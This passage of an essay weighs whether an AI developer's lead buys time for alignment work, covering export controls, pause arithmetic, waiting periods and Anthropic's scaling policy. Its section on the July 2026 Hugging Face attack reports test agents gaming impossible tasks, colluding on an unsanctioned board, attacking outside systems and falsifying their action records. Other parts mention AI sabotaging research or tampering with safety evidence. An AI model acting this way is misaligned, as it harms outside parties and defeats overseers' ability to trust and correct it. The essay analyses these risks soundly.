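A rival that steals the model itself avoids even that delay. A model's weights are the connection strengths set in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. The thief would reach the leader's present level at once, so the lead in the formula would drop to zero. The leader would still have more chips and could pull ahead again, but only by resuming capability work, which would end the pause.

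Security is essential to any plan that relies on a lead. Amodei said that better protecting the model weights was one of two main reasons for delaying Anthropic's next training run by at least six weeks. Astral Codex Ten notes that safety rules can also help with security. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights.

Companies can also use chips that the US government does not want them to have. According to Anthropic, US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. This is legal because US controls cover the sale of chips but not their use over the internet.

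Astral Codex Ten reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute the United States and China would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington also allowed sales of advanced chips to China. If total compute reached these ratios and grew ninefold a year, the US lead would be 19, 13 and 4 months, respectively.

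### Will AI-assisted research widen the lead?

AI systems that do research could make leads last much longer. The leader has the best of these systems and the most chips to run them on, so its methods may improve faster than the follower's. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

Suppose a leader has twice the follower's effective compute, which is a lead of 3.8 months if effective compute grows ninefold a year. The leader's AI researchers then speed up its progress, so its effective compute grows 81-fold in a year while the follower's still grows ninefold. At the end of that year, the leader has 18 times the follower's effective compute, a lead of almost 16 months at the follower's growth rate.

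Now suppose the leader's discoveries leak, or the follower's AI researchers are just as good, so that effective compute grows 81-fold for both. The leader still has twice as much, but its lead is less than two months. So very fast AI progress could make a lead much longer or almost worthless, depending on how well the leader keeps its methods and models to itself.

Followers have some ways to share in the speedup. Anthropic says Chinese companies already use American models as research tools. According to Interconnects, if AI systems need user data to keep improving, companies that release quickly could benefit most, and those companies are often Chinese.

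### What have export controls done?

The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, which should increase the US compute advantage and so lengthen the lead. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful". It cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from tighter controls, so its view needs some outside support.

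Executives at leading Chinese AI companies say a shortage of compute holds them back, and one at a large cloud company called the effect of getting restricted US chips "huge, really huge". Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, said the gap with the United States might actually be widening. These executives have a reason to complain, since they want more chips, but they are in a good position to know how much the shortage affects their work.

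Others doubt that the controls work or are worthwhile. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the idea behind them, that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Chinese companies responded to the restrictions by focusing on open models built with "good enough" technology, and that China's lag has shrunk from as much as five years to a few months. China Daily, a state newspaper, also presents the gap as closing. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile in order to influence American policy.

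A common objection is that the controls push China to make its own chips and use compute more efficiently. Astral Codex Ten replies that China would try to make its own chips anyway, and that researchers in both countries already work as hard as they can on efficiency. It finds no good evidence that Chinese models use compute more efficiently than American ones. The first reply is fairly convincing, but a shortage may still affect how much money and attention China gives to chipmaking.

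Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023, with no clear sign that export controls pushed them further back. But without the controls, Chinese companies might have caught up. The controls have also had less time to work than their dates suggest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled American chips and then smuggled in more. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much either, which would explain why the lead has stayed about the same. It expects export controls and China's difficulty in making chips to keep the gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years. After that, it thinks China has a better chance of catching up in chip production.

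## Why might being ahead give a developer time for alignment research?

Whether a lead of six months or so is worth having depends on what a developer could do with it. People who think a lead helps with alignment usually rely on four premises:

1. Making a powerful AI system safe takes time.
2. Some of the work is possible only on models close to the dangerous ones.
3. A developer with no lead cannot stop to do this work, because a less careful rival will overtake it.
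4. A developer with a lead can stop, do the work and still be in front.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) contains an early version of the whole argument, though he wasn't urging anyone to get ahead. He asked what would happen if AI developers published all their code and ideas, and one of his worries was that the front-runners would then be too close together for any of them to pause. Suppose researchers can design and test the controls for an AI system only once the rest of it works, and this takes another six months. In a close race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a team that doesn't.

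Other writers defend parts of the argument. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in a 2026 essay that safety takes time and that a lead can provide some, though perhaps not much. Amodei and several others argue mainly that time is most useful near the end.

### Safety work takes time

In an earlier essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith names three abilities that a civilization needs to develop AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous the next step will be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it.

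Restraint matters because safety progress may be too slow. If developers reach the next stage before they know how to make it safe, they must either wait or take the risk. Carlsmith thinks arguments about restraint sometimes fail to address this choice directly. If opponents of restraint admit that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, then their plan for those scenarios is to die. He expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are too few and too slow, but those systems will also need time.

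Waiting also means more deaths from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and every year brings some risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or ruins its future, at about 0.1% a year from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve each year for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades.

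By the same reckoning, a six-month pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by half a percentage point, and a smaller reduction might be enough. Half a point is small if the risk is anywhere near as high as many alignment researchers believe. A pause can therefore be worthwhile without solving the alignment problem, which Lifland and others think would take many years.

### Why a month near the end may be worth more

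Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He says that when people proposed a pause in 2023, the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so slowing down to work on their alignment seemed to him like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

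Amodei has a stake in this account, because a pause in 2023 would have stopped his company. The comparison with bacteria also goes too far. Before 2023, Lauro Langosco and colleagues had shown that a simple AI system can appear to learn one goal while learning another, which is one of alignment researchers' main worries. But it is hard to see how anyone could have studied groups of agents conspiring to cheat before agents were able to do so.

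Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI*, a 2023 series of posts, uses the term "crunch time" for the period shortly before developers deploy the critical models. By then researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. More people work on safety, and governments are more likely to be attentive. Developers can also take on the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a system safe, because the system that needs it exists. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes the related point that people now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but closer to the threshold they will only have to look at what existing systems can do.

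AI assistance could matter more than any of this. In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez guessed that a year of alignment research with AI assistants might be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year without them. At that rate, a six-month pause at the end would be worth two and a half to five years of unassisted research. Such assistants now exist, and by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research.

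The same assistants can also speed up capability work. Larsen and colleagues therefore add the condition that the assistants must either help alignment more than capabilities or exist before the slowdown begins. A developer that has stopped capability work meets this condition internally, since it can assign all its AI assistants to safety research. A competitor behind it will probably use most of its assistants to catch up.

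Time gained late has disadvantages too. Stein-Perlman warns that the world may be changing much faster by then, and that many of the benefits depend on people realizing they are near the end. The AI systems that do the research must also be trustworthy. If a misaligned model does most of the alignment work, extra months of its help could make things worse.

### Saving a lead for later

If time for alignment research is more valuable later, a leader should not use up its lead early. Stein-Perlman thinks that slowing AI now usually doesn't reduce the chances of slowing it later, since a policy that works once makes similar policies more likely. A lead is the exception, because a company that lets its rivals catch up now has no lead left to use later, when time may matter more.

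Only some ways of slowing AI would use up the lead. A temporary ban on training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations would hold back only the leaders, so everyone else would catch up. Raising the price of compute would slow all developers by roughly the same amount. Keeping research ideas secret would slow the followers most.

The argument about leads is awkward for people who want AI to slow down, because it seems to recommend going as fast as possible now and stopping later. Grace described a similar objection to slowing down in 2022. Amodei avoids this conclusion by calling for a coordinated slowdown. He wants outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, then agreements among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and the rate of progress, and then agreements with authoritarian governments. He expects this to give developers time while preserving their commercial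 advantage and the United States' lead. Amodei's essay is therefore good support for the value of extra time late in AI development, but weaker support for the idea that one company should build up a lead and then use it to slow down alone.

A developer that saves its lead for later alignment research must also know when to use it. If it pauses development a year too early, its rivals catch up before the most useful research is possible, and if it pauses a month too late, it may already have built the dangerous system. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a developer with a lead will need to use it very soon.

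### How to spend a six-month lead

Suppose a leader is six months ahead and its follower progresses at a steady speed. If the leader stops, it has six months before the follower catches up. If it continues at half speed, the follower gains half a month every month, so the leader has twelve months. But by then the leader's models have also advanced by six months of normal progress.

If the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of normal speed, the follower catches up after *L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months.

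| Leader's speed | Time until the follower draws level | Leader's progress by then, in months at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 6 months | 0 |
| Quarter speed | 8 months | 2 |
| Half speed | 12 months | 6 |
| Three-quarter speed | 24 months | 18 |

The last two columns always differ by six months. A leader that slows down gradually gets no more extra time than one that stops, because it spreads the same six months over a series of more capable models.

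Stopping is better than slowing down if the developer knows where the danger begins. Slowing down lets it study newer models, which helps if the present ones are too weak to show the important problems. But a developer that doesn't know where the danger begins could still reach it at half speed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalls comparing Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. Since reading Amodei's November essay, he thinks 85 would have been closer to what Amodei is offering.

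Carlsmith prefers restraint that continues at each new level of capability, with safety standards that developers must meet before going on. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause that solves the problem permanently. In the example, the leader could stop for two months at each of three levels instead of stopping once for six months.

A leader can also use its lead without slowing its research. Bostrom considers safety methods that make an AI system less effective, such as one that makes it run a hundred times slower. A developer far enough ahead could accept this handicap while it looks for a better method. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier examples, a method that triples the compute a system needs uses up six months of lead. A hundredfold handicap uses up 25 months, which is more than any developer has.

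### Does the follower keep its speed?

The example assumes that the follower's pace does not depend on the leader's, but it probably does, because followers learn from the leader's models and methods. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If a pause by the leader slows the follower to two-thirds of its old speed, the follower needs nine months to close a six-month gap.

The follower could also speed up. Investors might move their money to the company that is still improving its models, and researchers who want to build the next model might move there too. If the follower's speed rises by half, the leader has only four months.

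A follower can catch up even if it gets no more chips. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every 8 months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would match it in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. The halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so the developer with a tenth of the compute might need between 17 months and almost four years. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause if fewer people work on capabilities and less compute is available for experiments. AI systems that automate the research could make methods improve faster.

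### Can a developer without a lead wait too?

The argument assumes that a developer level with its rivals can't risk waiting. Carlsmith thinks whether waiting is too risky depends on what the rivals will do, and gives an example with two countries. If your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If your rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If you both go slowly, the chance is 10%.

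If you expect your rival to rush, you have good reason to rush too, because extinction is less likely if you win, and you prefer your own country's world order to your rival's. But if you expect your rival to go slowly, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and winning is probably not worth that. So each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does.

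Two developers that trust each other can both wait without either having a lead. But a rival may not believe in the danger, and then it will rush whatever the others do. Bostrom points out that this becomes more likely as the number of rivals near the frontier grows. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of going ahead regardless, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three rivals and 65% with ten.

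A developer can also stop and accept falling behind, which Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race. It can still do and publish safety research, but the companies that stay in the race are as dangerous as before. In 2022, Thomas Larsen and two colleagues guessed that the more safety-conscious companies were over six months ahead of less careful ones. Larsen himself nevertheless thought the strongest argument against trying to buy time was the risk that a less careful company would develop advanced AI first.

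A lead is most useful when rivals don't trust each other, which is also when they are most likely to race for one. Carlsmith warns that if everyone races ahead, even to gain time for safety work later, nobody may get much of a lead. A company with a lead also might not wait.

### Do today's models already show the problem?

A lead matters less if researchers can do the necessary work on today's models, because then every company can do it now. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that they can. It grew out of a test in which OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking tasks to do separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

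Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Some risked their own scores in experiments to get information for the group. Agents also worked out how to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined.

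Researchers can already study cheating, collusion and cover-ups in real systems. This supports Amodei's view that extra time is now useful. But it weakens the case for saving a lead, because a company doesn't need to be months ahead to study these failures, and a good fix would help everyone.

A fix that works on today's models may not work on much more capable ones. The agents in July left tens of thousands of messages and long written reasoning that investigators could read. They also worked hard to get around a check on their records that OpenAI had apparently never set up. A more capable system might make fewer mistakes and leave less evidence. If developers train today's models until people can no longer see them cheating, the developers may not know whether the training made the models honest or just more careful not to get caught.

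Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) in June that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thinks the leading companies' safety plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. If he is right about the phase shift, even a model just short of human level may be a poor guide to later models. Some alignment research would then have to wait for a model that is dangerous to build, and a developer would need enough of a lead to build, contain and study that model before anyone else has one.

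### Some work can't go faster with more people

Some research has to happen in order, because each step depends on what the last one found, so a developer may not be able to make up for a short lead by hiring more researchers. Larsen and colleagues suggest that sequential work could be what limits alignment research, though they don't argue for it at length.

METR's investigation of the July attack is a small example. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. After the first visit, they had questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so they came back to ask. They then found that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to examine a fuller set. Thirty investigators could have read many more records on the first visit, but they would still have been reading the incomplete set. The three also had AI agents do much of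 the reading, and found that the agents were often unreliable.

Research on new training methods can take much longer. Suppose each round takes four months: three to train and test a model, and one to work out what went wrong and what to try next. A six-month lead then allows one and a half rounds. With ten times as many researchers and enough chips, the developer can try more methods in each round but can't fit in more rounds. If AI assistants do the one-month part ten times as fast, each round still takes 3.1 months, so the lead allows fewer than two rounds.

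The developer can shorten the rounds by using more chips for each training run, and a leader that has stopped capability work should have plenty to spare. It can also experiment on smaller models, which train faster, but the results may not carry over to the big one. In this example, AI assistance makes each round only about 1.3 times as fast. For a year with AI assistants to be worth 5 to 10 ordinary years, most alignment research would have to be work that many researchers can do at once, or the assistants would have to learn much more from each experiment.

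## How much time can a lead buy, and how much does alignment need?

A leader can use its lead for short delays as well as for one long pause. Anthropic is delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later models more capable. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. On December 1, 2026, Lifland published the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long each measure would delay dangerous AI.

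| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5 to 5 months |

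The figures for waiting periods assume that companies keep to those periods throughout takeoff, when AI goes from speeding up research to far surpassing people.

### Why the delays are so short

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimates on a computer model of recursive self-improvement. Gould and Bostock point out that a waiting period doesn't stop the research, because the company carries on with the best AI system that has finished waiting, which is only slightly behind its newest one.

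Suppose a company's current model makes its research 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a new model would make it 3 times as fast. If the company waits 60 days before using the new model, it does the equivalent of 150 days of unaided research in that time instead of 180. With the new model, the missing 30 days' worth takes 10 days, so the wait delays the company's research by 10 days.

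The wait delays research more when each model is much better than the last. If the new model would make research 10 times as fast and the old one makes it 3 times as fast, then in a 60-day wait the company does 180 days' worth of research instead of 600, and needs 42 days with the new model to make up the difference. These delays add up from one model to the next, which helps explain why the later milestone in the table slips further than the earlier one.

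The six-week delay to pretraining has even less effect, because almost everything else continues. Larsen and Dean (2026) write in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a measure slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as compute or labor, or makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. A company that starts one training run late still has its researchers, chips and existing models. It can spend the six weeks improving its methods and start with a better plan. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay.

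A wait can delay dangerous capabilities, and it also gives people time to test a model before the company relies on it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing until the wait is over. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only in large groups of agents or on long tasks. Two weeks of testing could prevent a disaster even if it hardly delayed superintelligence.

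### How reliable are the estimates?

Lifland says the figures are medians of wide distributions and very uncertain. The estimate for the 60 to 90-day period also assumes, generously in his view, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might avoid such a rule by improving its models in steps too small to count.

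Gould and Bostock ran the same model separately and looked at a later milestone, superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. These results fit Lifland's but can't confirm them, because any mistake in the model would affect both. A simpler calculation gives a similarly short delay. Häggström optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each one.

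The model's forecasts depend heavily on how quickly AI gets better at judging research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the model by separating two skills: choosing small experiments whose results hold up at large scale, and knowing whether higher test scores reflect a real improvement. The second skill is harder to train because it is hard to measure. If AI learns both skills equally fast, the adapted model forecasts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything in June 2027. If AI learns the second skill a sixth as fast, the forecast moves to February 2029.

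That 20-month difference is far longer than any delay in the table. But it is a difference in when the milestone arrives, and an error in that date needn't mean an equal error in the delay. If AI progress accelerates less than the AI Futures Project expects, a waiting period will probably delay it less too, because older models will be less of a handicap. There would also be more time before the danger arrives.

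### What would it take to buy a year?

Larsen and Dean estimate that a year's delay would require limiting capability research to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, so the limit would cut that share by about three-quarters. If progress depends on research compute to the power of 0.45, as in Greenblatt's formula, that cut alone would roughly halve the speed of software progress. AI systems that do research run on the same chips, so the company would lose research labor too.

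Most estimates put the US lead over China at less than a year, so if the limit applied only to American companies, a Chinese company might catch up before the year was over. Larsen and Dean also think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to agree on something that lasts longer.

A limit on compute slows research immediately, while a waiting period has most of its effect later, once AI is doing more of the work. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore favors combining the two if politics allowed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer waiting period than Amodei does, perhaps letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. That would also delay when an AI system doing research becomes capable enough to sabotage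 it, or to train its successor to share its goals.

The AI Futures Project, like Amodei, thinks a month gained late in takeoff is worth more than a month gained early. But a fixed limit on compute gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak, which the group calls the opposite of what is wanted.

### A faster pace gives people no more time

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra measures fast progress by how many years of work at the old human pace a field completes in one calendar year. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a field does 30 months of work in three months. A leader that pauses for three months then holds back 30 months' worth of new capability, but its human researchers still have only three months to work.

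Acceleration also shortens the lead if the follower speeds up too. At ten times the old pace, a follower that was three months behind catches up with a paused leader in about nine days. To keep a three-month lead at the new pace, the leader needs models that are ahead by 30 months of progress at the old pace, and it then has three months to understand far less familiar systems.

AI can speed up safety research too, but the slowest part of the work limits the gain. If people must do a fraction *h* of the work at their own speed, and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *k*) times as fast. The table shows what a three-month lead would be worth if AI does its part ten times as fast.

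| Share of the work that stays at human speed | Overall speedup | Work done in three months, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 5.5 months |
| 20% | 3.6× | 11 months |
| 5% | 6.9× | 21 months |
| None | 10× | 30 months |

Nobody knows what share of alignment research will stay at human speed. That share includes reading results, deciding whether to believe them and agreeing on what to do. Training runs and long experiments can also slow the work. The share may be large if people insist on checking everything important. They could get much more research by checking very little, but they would have to trust the AI systems that did it.

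### How much time does alignment need?

*Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but is careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of building an aligned AI. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

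He argues mostly by analogy with ordinary engineering. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs extra checking. NASA has paid 100 times the usual cost per line to write almost bug-free code for some projects. In the same way, developers of an aligned AI would have to build monitoring tools, test for longer, and reject fast methods that they could not understand. They would also have to stop and investigate surprises instead of trying patches until the system seemed to work. Since they wouldn't know which part would fail, they would need precautions everywhere.

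The analogies make it plausible that safety takes extra time, but they are weak evidence for the 50% figure. NASA's figure measures cost, not time, and a rich company could spend more without taking longer. Some safety work also pays for itself, because customers want models that follow instructions. On the other hand, 50% is Yudkowsky's minimum, and it applies to a project that may have only slightly better than a one-in-four chance of success.

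Even that minimum could use up a whole lead. If a careless project would take 18 months to get through takeoff, a careful one would need at least nine months more. That is longer than any American company's lead over its closest American rival, and about as long as the US lead over China. If takeoff would take six months, the minimum is only three more, but there is no obvious reason why faster progress would require less checking.

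Others estimate how long the world should delay superintelligence. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years. He says the AI Futures Project does not expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI helping. These views are partly compatible, because a large reduction in a high risk can still leave a serious one. But Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that the United States could probably make the risk very small without an international slowdown, and they disagree on that point.

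The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the plan depends on a verified deal between the United States and China, which would forbid rapid intelligence explosions and keep AI progress closer to its historical pace. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the same interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the plan includes a pause in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top experts. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months.

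The 2040 date partly reflects the plan's aim to spread power among more companies and countries, so it isn't a pure estimate of how long alignment takes. Other researchers don't name a length of time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Such a pause wouldn't end on a set date before the work was done. But a company with a limited lead can't promise to wait that long, because its rivals may catch up first.

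### What can each amount of time achieve?

Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 post *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* sorts plans by how much time developers will have, which depends mainly on who is willing to slow down.

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major powers, under a strong international agreement | about 10 years |
| B | The US government, which makes a long lead a national priority | 1 to 3 years |
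| C | The leading company, without much government help | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Only a small group inside the leading company | almost none |

Today's leads fit Plan C. Amodei estimates the US lead over China at 6 to 12 months, which is mostly too short even for Plan B. The government would have to lengthen it by protecting American models from theft, tightening export controls or slowing China down.

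The AI Futures Project also calls its fallback Plan B. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have it resume development only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. The United States would then go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

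The AI Futures Project uses made-up numbers to illustrate what going as slowly as possible might achieve. In its example, takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With strict limits on the risk each company may take, the United States might cut that chance to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99<sup>54</sup> ≈ 42%. By Carlsmith's reckoning, in which cutting the risk by half a percentage point justifies a six-month delay, the slowdown would be easily worthwhile, though a 40% chance of losing control of the world to AI would remain.

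Slowing down might shrink the lead less than expected, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models and methods to copy. But the plan requires the United States to know how close China is. If it believes it is eight months ahead and is really five months ahead, it will go too slowly and lose its lead before it realizes. If it underestimates its lead, it will rush unnecessarily.

### Can AI do the work within a short lead?

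Alignment may need many years of research, but a company may have only a few months to do it. The main hope for closing that gap is that AI systems will do most of the research.

AI systems already do well at research tasks with a clear score, such as making training code run faster. Some alignment work has a clear score, but much of it doesn't. ronbodkin argues that AI is hard to train for work whose real value is hard to measure, partly because a system that games the measure is hard to catch. Alignment research has the same problem, since a method can make a model look honest without making it honest.

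There is a little evidence that AI models are still weak at safety research. METR had models design new tests for AI, a task close to what safety researchers do, and its staff found none of the tests useful. That is only one task, and later models may do better at it.

If AI systems learn to judge research as well as people do, their speed and numbers could make up for a very short lead. Suppose they think 50 times as fast as people and gain another factor of 3 by working around the clock. Suppose also that a company replaces 1,000 human researchers with 100,000 AI researchers, but gains only a factor of 10 because many of them duplicate one another's work. The thinking part of research would then be 50 × 3 × 10 = 1,500 times as fast.

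The company would lose most of that speed if people checked the work. To check a new theory, a person has to read it, learn its techniques and develop a feel for where it might go wrong, which can take almost as long as doing the research. Other AI systems could help, but then people would have to trust those systems too. If checking held the whole project to a tenfold speedup, a three-month lead would give only 30 months' worth of research.

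Poor judgment matters more when time is short. Suppose a project has to choose between two directions four times, and each wrong choice wastes a round of research. Someone who is right 80% of the time makes all four choices correctly about 41% of the time, compared with 13% for someone who is right 60% of the time. A company with plenty of chips could try both directions each time, but somebody would still have to recognize which result was better. Until AI can do that, people will have to, and that is the slow part of the work.

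A later roadmap that Greenblatt co-wrote tries to make the task small enough for a lead of 1 to 12 months. In it, the leading company pauses when its AI systems are just capable enough to take over AI research, including safety research. The company spends most of its lead making those systems trustworthy and good at safety work, then hands the research over to them while some of the lead remains. This way, people would only need to align one generation of AI well enough for it to align the next, rather than align superintelligence themselves.

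The roadmap is a rough draft, and it describes an AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows it. The handover has to come early because people work so slowly. If the remaining problems would take people 25 years, finishing them in three months requires a hundredfold speedup, so less than 1% of the work can stay at human speed. People would have to leave nearly all judgments about what is safe to the AI systems and decide within the same few months whether those systems deserved that trust.

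## Would a leading developer spend its lead on safety?

A lead gives time for alignment research only if the leader is willing to stop and use it. Anthropic has made the clearest written promise to do so, in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026). The promise applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

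This is close to the recommendation that follows from the argument about leads. Its value depends on how likely the conditions are to hold and on who decides whether they do.

### When would Anthropic have to wait?

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI, and looks likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this second test is not met if help from AI only makes up for a slowdown that has other causes.

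If Cotra is right that Anthropic already meets the second test, the promise now depends on what competitors are about to build. Google DeepMind's mixed statements in October and November about its own acceleration are hardly "clear evidence" that no competitor is close.

Appendix A covers two other situations, and leaves out an important one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or its lead is no longer significant |
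| Every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match their safety or better it, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and cannot show that its models are safe | Nothing specific |

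The last situation worries people most and may well be the most likely. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

To make a strong argument, Anthropic would have to show that even a well-funded state was unlikely to steal its models, that no insider, including its chief executive, could misuse them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models were unlikely to cause one on their own. By the time it makes that argument, AI systems may be doing much of the safety analysis, so people would also have to consider whether those systems had tampered with the evidence.

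If the safety work takes years, the lead will run out first. Anthropic doesn't say how long a "significant" lead is. If it were four months ahead and considered two months the shortest significant lead, its promise would commit it to waiting two months.

### Who decides?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then share the assessment and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. The board and the trust must approve the assessment if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies already create similar risks.

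An outside reviewer must examine the assessment if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer can disagree in public but can't order a delay. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, but Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

Since September, Anthropic has gone further than the policy requires by letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. They include METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) doubts this will work without government enforcement. He points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. Evaluators who earn far less will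 be tempted to apply for those jobs, and if they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company.

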